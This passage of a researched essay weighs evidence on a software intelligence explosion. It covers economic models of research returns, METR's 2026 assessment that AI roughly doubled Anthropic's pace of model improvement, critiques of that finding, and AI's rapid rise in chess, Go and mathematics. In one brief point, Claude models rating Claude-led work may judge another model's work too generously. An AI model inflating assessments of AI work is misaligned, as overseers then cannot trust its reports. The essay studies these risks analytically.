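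Even if a ceiling exists, it may be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, which makes labour and computing weak complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about thirtyfold, so a decade of progress would take about four months. A shortage of computers could therefore prevent an explosion in the strict sense and still leave outsiders with very little time.

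### Two conditions instead of one

All these estimates treat better software as equivalent to more researchers, whereas Tadepalli keeps capability and efficiency apart. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing does on those tasks. In his model, each 1% rise in the level of technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the two kinds of improvement have their own returns:

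- efficiency returns = λη/β
- capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

An explosion requires both to be above 1, and the lower of the two determines how sharply progress accelerates in the long run.

Making AI more efficient at the tasks it can already do can't substitute for making it able to do new ones, because the tasks left to people limit total research. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and becomes infinitely efficient at them, while people concentrate on the other half. At Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, total research rises to about six times what the people could do alone and stays there until AI learns to do a new task.

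Gains in capability can't replace gains in efficiency either. If AI learns new tasks but never needs less computing power to run, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and each task gets less of their capacity. Total research can't exceed the combined output of the human staff and a fixed AI workforce. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

#### Efficiency

Tadepalli measures efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a continuous growth rate of about 0.86. For efficiency, he combines four estimates that differ enormously. The last column of the table shows the returns each estimate would imply on its own.

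| Evidence on efficiency | Growth per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, with hardware gains removed | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale, from retraining older language models | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

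The weighted average of efficiency returns is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At that average, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time cumulative research effort doubles. Acceleration requires just over 2 times, so returns about 6% lower would prevent an explosion.

The cost of running models gets half the weight because it determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. But the cost data come from a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, whereas the staff figures start in 2022. Dividing instead by the growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, only about 23% a year, would put the returns above 4. If computing for experiments also counts as a research input, the returns fall to 0.8.

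#### Capability

No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli infers capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the hours a skilled person needs to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to computing power.

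To estimate the share of research that longer horizons would automate, he needs to know how much work consists of long tasks. He fits a curve to the times people took on METR's test tasks and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The fit depends on just 15 tasks longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clearly defined goals, unlike much real research. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so the value of 0.61 comes from a model of automation in the wider economy. The estimate would stay above 1 despite some of these errors. Fitting the curve to all tasks longer than an hour lowers it to about 1.4, as does setting σ to zero, but doing both lowers it to about 0.5.

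#### The simulations

Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and the data are too noisy for a precise probability.

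He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

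The model leaves out computing for experiments, so it can't be used to answer the objection that Whitfill and Wu investigated. It also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, except as a gain in efficiency, and it never reaches full automation. The first omission makes an explosion look more likely, and the second probably makes it look less likely.

### How much progress fits into a year

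Even a correct value of *r* wouldn't show how far AI could improve before software reached its limits. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate that improvement in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, and it assumes the company gets no more computers. Each run draws four inputs at random.

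| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Interviews with AI researchers and a simple economic formula |
| Returns to research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Data on computer vision, with adjustments |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with the human brain |
| Doublings of speed from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judgement |

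The returns fall steadily as the software improves and reach zero at the limit. At least three years of AI progress happen within one year in 57% of the runs, and within four months in 41%. At least ten years of progress happen within one year in 18% of the runs, and within four months in 12%.

These are years of overall progress, and Davidson and Houlden assume that only half of recent progress came from software, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speed-up would achieve that in a year without any acceleration, and the median initial speed-up is eightfold. The 57% therefore depends heavily on the guess about the initial jump. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one requires software to improve twenty times as fast as before, averaged over the year, which usually takes high returns and distant limits as well as a large initial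 jump.

Davidson and Houlden reached their median of 1.2 for the returns through several adjustments. They begin with 1.4, from the record of computer vision. They double it because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and then raise it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining. They lower it to 3 because experiments would get no extra computing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for discoveries that people and weaker AI would make before full automation. Without the two upward adjustments, the result would be well below 1.

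In one variation, the company must retrain its AI from scratch for each new generation, which hardly changes the results. In another, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, but this variation also assumes higher returns and more distant limits.

The estimate of the limits is the most speculative. Davidson and Houlden think that training could become 100 to a million times more efficient before matching human learning, and then another 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient. They get the second range by multiplying guesses about several possible gains, such as 3- to 300-fold from better teaching material and 3- to 30-fold from fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning.

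A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* asked on an online forum why that last range stopped at 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. The reader saw no argument for the choice and objected that equations and thousands of simulated runs made the forecast look much better founded than it was. The estimate of the initial speed-up came partly from asking five AI company employees. Davidson and Houlden also concede in the study's notes that they knew of no good evidence on how much extra researchers duplicate one another's work.

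Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the study is long because it examines each input from several angles. Writing the assumptions as numbers lets other people change them and see what happens. He agreed that he had probably understated the uncertainty about the limits, removed the word "exactly" from the study's description of its aim, and added warnings about guesswork. In response to another comment, he raised the upper bound on improvement beyond the brain by a factor of a million. This raised the estimated chance of ten years of progress in one year by about ten percentage points, but barely changed the chance of three years of progress in one year.

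The reply is a convincing defence of using a model, but it doesn't improve the model's inputs. The simulation is most useful for finding which guesses matter. Its percentages are the considered opinion of two specialists, based partly on the same evidence as the other estimates. Tadepalli's efficiency figure, for instance, partly depends on the same measurement of progress in computer vision.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

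Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of the existing records has little left to offer, and they call for experiments on three matters:

- **Data.** Researchers could vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, an explosion driven by new algorithms would look less likely, although AI might also be able to improve the data.
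- **Computing budgets.** An experimenter could give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much they improve the software. This would test directly whether thought can replace computing.
- **Scale.** Training the same algorithms at many sizes would show whether methods that win in small tests also win in large ones. If they do, a shortage of computing for experiments matters less.

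Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure how well labour replaces computing. The main obstacle is that a test at the scale of the largest training runs needs as much computing power as those runs, and very few organisations have that much. One reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal doubted that such experiments would reveal much that ordinary AI research doesn't already cover. The reader would rather study what keeps AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty in learning on the job.

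In a November 2025 experiment, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. Tadepalli reports that the innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of 2.6 for everything else. The lowest figure in Tadepalli's table comes from this experiment.

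The result suggests that much of what earlier studies counted as software progress would have helped far less if hardware had not grown. It also means that small experiments could have missed some of the best ideas. But a company that owns a huge stock of computers can test ideas at large scale, and may not yet have found all the ones that work at that scale. The experiment lowers the plausible range for *r* under fixed hardware but does not show that *r* is below 1.

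Some of the missing evidence wouldn't require experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient. The companies could work out much of this from their own accounts, whereas outside investors have to rely on old papers, open models and estimates of staff numbers.

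## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies can see how fast their own models are improving long before anyone else can. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, study it for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the current speed-up probably came from AI.

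### METR's estimate

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the time of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

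METR compared the recent pace with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Its best guess is that the pace doubled, but it would not be surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. AI may have improved less at messier work, such as deciding which line of research deserves a year of effort.

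By METR's account, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. Mowshowitz reads the removal as a hint that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, written for the Associated Press, that METR's staff did not fully agree about the hidden evidence.

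### The index behind the number

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models don't all have to be run on the same benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link Anthropic's index to the public one, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

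METR looks for acceleration by plotting the scores against time, fitting two straight lines that meet at a break, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. With the break in October 2025, the ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent trend on METR's graph is 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. This assumes that a point means the same amount of progress at every level, which nobody can check directly.

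Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

The conclusion also depends on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos, a new and larger family of models, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's figures from the spring of 2026 fit that explanation. The first Mythos model scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, or about five months of progress, while Claude Opus 4.7, a later release, was only 1 point above it. The unreleased models continue the steeper climb, which makes a jump alone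 unlikely. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more serious challenge to METR's result in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread begun two years earlier. The pace of frontier AI progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody credited that doubling to AI doing research, because the AI agents of the time weren't good enough. OpenAI's models began improving faster then, but Anthropic's didn't until about a year later, when their pace rose by a similar factor. So the doubling that METR measured might be a delayed version of the same one-off gain from reasoning training.

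METR's findings leave some room for this. METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI became the main cause afterwards. But OpenAI's line stayed steep after its 2024 break without much help from AI agents, so Anthropic's line staying steep is not in itself evidence that AI is responsible.

Data from one company can't show whether AI assistance or a late catch-up caused the speed-up, because nobody can observe an Anthropic that adopted the same training methods without using Claude. Comparable internal data from OpenAI and Google would help. If AI assistance is the cause, every company with strong models should have sped up in 2026, whereas a late catch-up should appear only at Anthropic. The ratio of 1.4 for all developers is slight evidence for a catch-up, though it presumably leaves out the other companies' unreleased models. A company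 that is catching up can also improve faster than the field, so Anthropic's pace may overstate how fast the frontier is moving.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but its reasons for crediting AI are among the material that Anthropic removed.

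METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop the pace from rising further over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

Anthropic had given the public a more cautious picture in a risk report published in August 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It also said that research was significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely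 too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its earlier review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

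The difference between 1.97 and "not yet a factor of 2" is tiny, but it has consequences under Anthropic's policy. Under that policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities improve, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market listing prospectus that it might meet this threshold imminently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

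### Work led by Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the estimate could be wrong if they confused leading the work with assisting, or judged another model's work too generously.

The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The two published endpoints fit very different curves. If the share of work Claude leads keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, it will reach half by February 2027 and all of it a year later. If the odds that Claude leads a given piece of work instead keep growing by the same factor each month, as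 often happens when a new technology spreads, the share would pass half by about October 2026.

Neither curve measures the speed of research. A company can hand a quarter of its work to AI and move no faster if people then spend their time checking the results. The share of work done by AI can also rise because AI makes it easy to do many small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

### Why more code isn't the same as more progress

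People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. AI increased that time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The AI tools in that trial are long out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer ones, the results suggested a modest speed-up. By then a growing share of programmers didn't want to work without AI, so the people who gained most from it were probably missing from the sample. METR turned to surveys, which avoid this problem but again depend on people judging their own gains accurately. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times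 as valuable. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, about when the trial was finding a slowdown. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than other respondents.

By Anthropic's count, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This needn't mean eight times as much research. Suppose a project takes 40 hours, with 20 spent writing code and 20 spent choosing what to test and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 hours, and the researcher finishes about 1.8 times as many projects. If coding took no time at all, the researcher would finish twice as many. And if the company's computers can run only 1.5 times as many experiments as before, the researcher spends the rest of the saved time waiting.

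In this example, if every project needed the same amount of code, twice as many projects would need only twice as much code, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of a note by METR's Thomas Kwa. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that coding was more than half of the job, that extra code can replace some of the other work, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and on that assumption every standard economic model he tried implies that AI coding tools alone more than double a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Another reader described a company where AI made it cheaper to test product ideas, but people found good ideas about as often as before.

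### From faster researchers to faster models

Cotra works backwards from METR's result. If models are improving twice as fast, how much faster must the researchers be working? The answer is much more than twice, for three reasons:

1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power. If training compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to supply the whole increase. Cotra estimates that it must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
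2. Software progress needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments grows as before, researchers have to work 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce still grows at its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about tenfold.

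Cotra uses "tenfold" to mean that it is as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passed outside, and did everything faster, including thinking and reading. This is different from each researcher becoming a team of ten. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring, no matter how many people it hired.

The tenfold figure is sensitive to its inputs. The table applies the first two steps to several of METR's ratios, assuming that software previously supplied half of all progress. The last column gives computing twice the weight of labour, in line with the spending shares Ho and Whitfill used.

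| Overall pace | Software progress | Researchers' speed, equal weights | Researchers' speed, labour one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 4.6 | 21 | 97 |

Hardly anyone would believe that Anthropic's researchers work 97 times as fast as they used to. So if AI really has doubled the pace, a shortage of computers probably holds research back less than the last column assumes.

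Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up agrees well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their gain from internal models at about twelvefold. These reports are weak support, because the programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own productivity. Only months earlier, the AI safety group Redwood Research had written in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a fourfold gain was very unlikely, if it meant that staff did everything four times as fast. Redwood doubted that the employees who reported such gains meant this.

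### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra adds that this faster pace will itself increase, because better models will speed up the researchers even more, and they will then produce the next models sooner. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating this loop leads to superintelligence within a year.

The answer depends heavily on the strength of the loop, illustrated here with round numbers that are not Cotra's. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled, so that a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes six months, and that each year's worth doubles the pace again. The next year's worth takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and the whole series adds up to twelve months, like Yudkowsky's series of shrinking generations. If it takes two years' worth of progress to double the pace, the total is 24 months, and if it takes four, the total is 48 months.

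METR's data rule out part of this range. A twelve-month series that started in October 2025 would have finished by now, but a 24-month series could still be under way. Its first step would be the past year, in which Anthropic made two years of progress at the old pace. The pace would now be rising to four times the old one, with twelve months left in the series. But the same data also fit a pace that doubled once and then held steady. It is hard to distinguish these two cases using the index, because a fit with two straight lines gives the later period a single constant slope. Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn from at least 1.5 to about 1.7, and METR later estimated 1.9, but Mowshowitz attributes the increase to 1.9 to the inclusion of more internal models.

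Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that are easy to run together. He takes METR's result as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, and only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback into three stages:

- **Better models provide more research labour.** This link looks much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate rise in the index went with a large rise in useful labour.
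- **More labour provides more research.** A doubling without more computing rules out the view that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. A shortage of computers could still become a problem a little later.
- **More research provides better models.** Some of the recent speed-up came from reasoning training, which made progress easier for everyone, so this link may be a little stronger too.

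His second point bears on the model in which Whitfill and Wu found that labour could hardly replace experiments. If METR is right about the cause, and Anthropic's computing power for experiments hasn't also surged, that model is too pessimistic for the present range. METR's published finding about computing power is about training, not experiments.

### The case that the loop is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam had argued the opposite six weeks before METR's report, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects progress to remain extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but does not expect a sudden explosion. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive gains in test scores bring sharply diminishing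 returns in practice. Keeping up the present pace, he adds, already takes exponentially growing resources and may require better AI. He also sees no sign of runaway acceleration in the record.

METR's result counts against Naam's claim about acceleration, at least for Anthropic. The steepest part of the trend comes from models that outsiders couldn't see when he wrote. His claim about the strength of the loop is harder to dismiss, because even a weak loop can produce an initial doubling that later fades.

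Naam's margin looks too wide. If loop strength works like the returns to research effort, with 1 as the threshold, his estimate is equivalent to a value between 0.1 and 0.2. Almost every estimate from historical data is higher, including most of those that allow for a fixed stock of computers. The main exception is the figure of 0.10 from retrained language models, which by design excludes gains that depend on scale.

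Naam also draws on OpenAI's data about its own research, which he believes show how weak the loop is. Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds METR's conclusion consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. OpenAI is betting on a strong loop. According to the introduction to Naam's essay, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that the company prioritizes AI that can do AI research over models that sell.

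Naam grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next, and he asks for better data, some of which should arrive in the next year. If a year's worth of progress at the old rate is enough to double the pace, Anthropic's models will be improving at four times the old rate by about May 2027. If the speed-up was a single gain from new training methods, they will still be improving at about twice the old rate. Even METR may find it hard to tell which has happened. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest evaluation of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

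## How quickly AI has passed human level in single fields

METR's figures cover one company over about two years. Records of AI's progress in chess, Go and mathematics go back further, and in each field AI has gone from amateur level to doing things no person had done.

### Chess and Go

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, a scale on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. A beginner is rated about 800. The first complete chess program seems to have played at that level in 1957, although the figure comes from an unsourced graph. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Chess programs had taken about 49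 years to go from beginner to champion level.

By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558. Programs gained about 43 points a year up to 2006 and about 47 a year afterwards, so progress hardly changed pace when they overtook people. At that rate, gaining 400 points took more than eight years. Some of the gain came from faster computers. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program of 1984 ran at 4 MHz and the best of 2020 at 3.6 GHz, 900 times the clock speed.

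Progress in Go was also slow at first. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Thirty years later, in May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the highest-ranked player in the world. That October, DeepMind revealed a version that had learned only by playing against itself and had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games.

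That score corresponds to about 360 Elo points, which took chess programs nearly eight years to gain. Games between two closely related programs may exaggerate the difference, and DeepMind probably had the new version before announcing it. Even so, Go programs went from champion level to far beyond it several times faster than chess programs did. Today's language models also learn partly by trial and error, so Go is probably the better precedent for them.

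### Mathematics

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. But that summer Google DeepMind released AlphaProof, a specialised system that Wang, in *Mathematics in the Age of Machines*, describes as able to solve problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Wang wasn't surprised, since the contestants themselves train heavily on practice problems. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad.

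Early in 2026, AI began to solve open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sceptics pointed out that perhaps nobody had tried these problems, or that similar solutions were already in print. Later results were harder to dismiss. In May, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs among *n* dots can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI published ten AI proofs in mathematics and computer science.

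Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, rose just as steeply. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best AI scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). Epoch now has to test AI on questions that people can't answer either. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) introduces its next benchmark, which contains 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026.

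In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI proof that settles one of them by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). OpenAI had its model try all six problems that were then unsolved. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026).

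Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and finished in about 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the output for all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would come to about $6.5 million.

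The 88 hours exclude earlier work that may have helped. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI began only after it heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and a rumour of success makes it easier to justify spending millions on a problem. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work, and that its proof differs significantly from theirs. It thinks it unlikely that data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but can't rule it out.

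The Riemann hypothesis is another of the seven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites Alpöge's 20 November report of a Lean formalization of the hypothesis and its generalized form as a recent example of AI progress.

| Field | Starting point | End point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
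| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Win over the top-ranked player, 2017 | At least 30 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| Mathematical proof | Few school competition problems, 2024 | A Millennium Prize problem, September 2026 | About 2 years |

The figure for images, also from AI Impacts, covers a much narrower range than the others, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, also describes a trend towards faster crossings. It says that AI took until 2015 to match people on some benchmarks from 1998, and that it has matched people faster and faster on newer ones.

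### Proofs and questions

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord points out that machines have been taking over parts of mathematics for a century. Calculation once filled roughly half the working lives of eminent mathematicians, until computers took it over completely. Over the last 40 years, software has largely automated the manipulation of symbols, such as solving equations. Machines are now taking over proof too, but Ord thinks the deeper work of asking good questions and opening new fields remains.

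More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the unit distance problem by working through them one by one. Mathematicians somehow find the important questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the others. A yes-or-no question already contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it.

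New fields are rarer and matter more. Ord thinks someone could have explained curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but people took another two thousand years to think of either.

Ord sees little evidence on whether AI can do these things, because nobody has a good benchmark for questions. He accepts that AI may learn to do them very quickly. Without a benchmark, developers also lack a reliable reward for training the skill. The value of a new concept can take very long to become clear, even a century, as the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed in a June 2026 interview with Patel.

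### Patel's analogy with AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who now expects superintelligence by 2030, accepts most of Ord's description but concludes that AI can do a great deal without being able to ask profound questions, since it solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Patel thinks AI research needs the ability even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a concept such as the group or the coordinate grid more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can find out by trying it. Deep learning has advanced for about 15 years without much new theory.

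On this view, AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI does best, where persistence and wide reading turn up combinations that people have missed. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. By then, many researchers had identified its main ingredient, a technique called attention. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

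In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he argues that if AI becomes good at the narrow job of AI research, it could make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting models would be better at everything else.

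Cindy Wu, another critic, argues that most of the work is defining what to measure. Developers have to turn a vague idea such as intelligence into a score that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel replies that good measures already exist. In pretraining, researchers can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen. They can also test how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods that work on one measure tend to work on others. For example, the transformer was first built for translation, and reasoning models started with school mathematics and simple coding.

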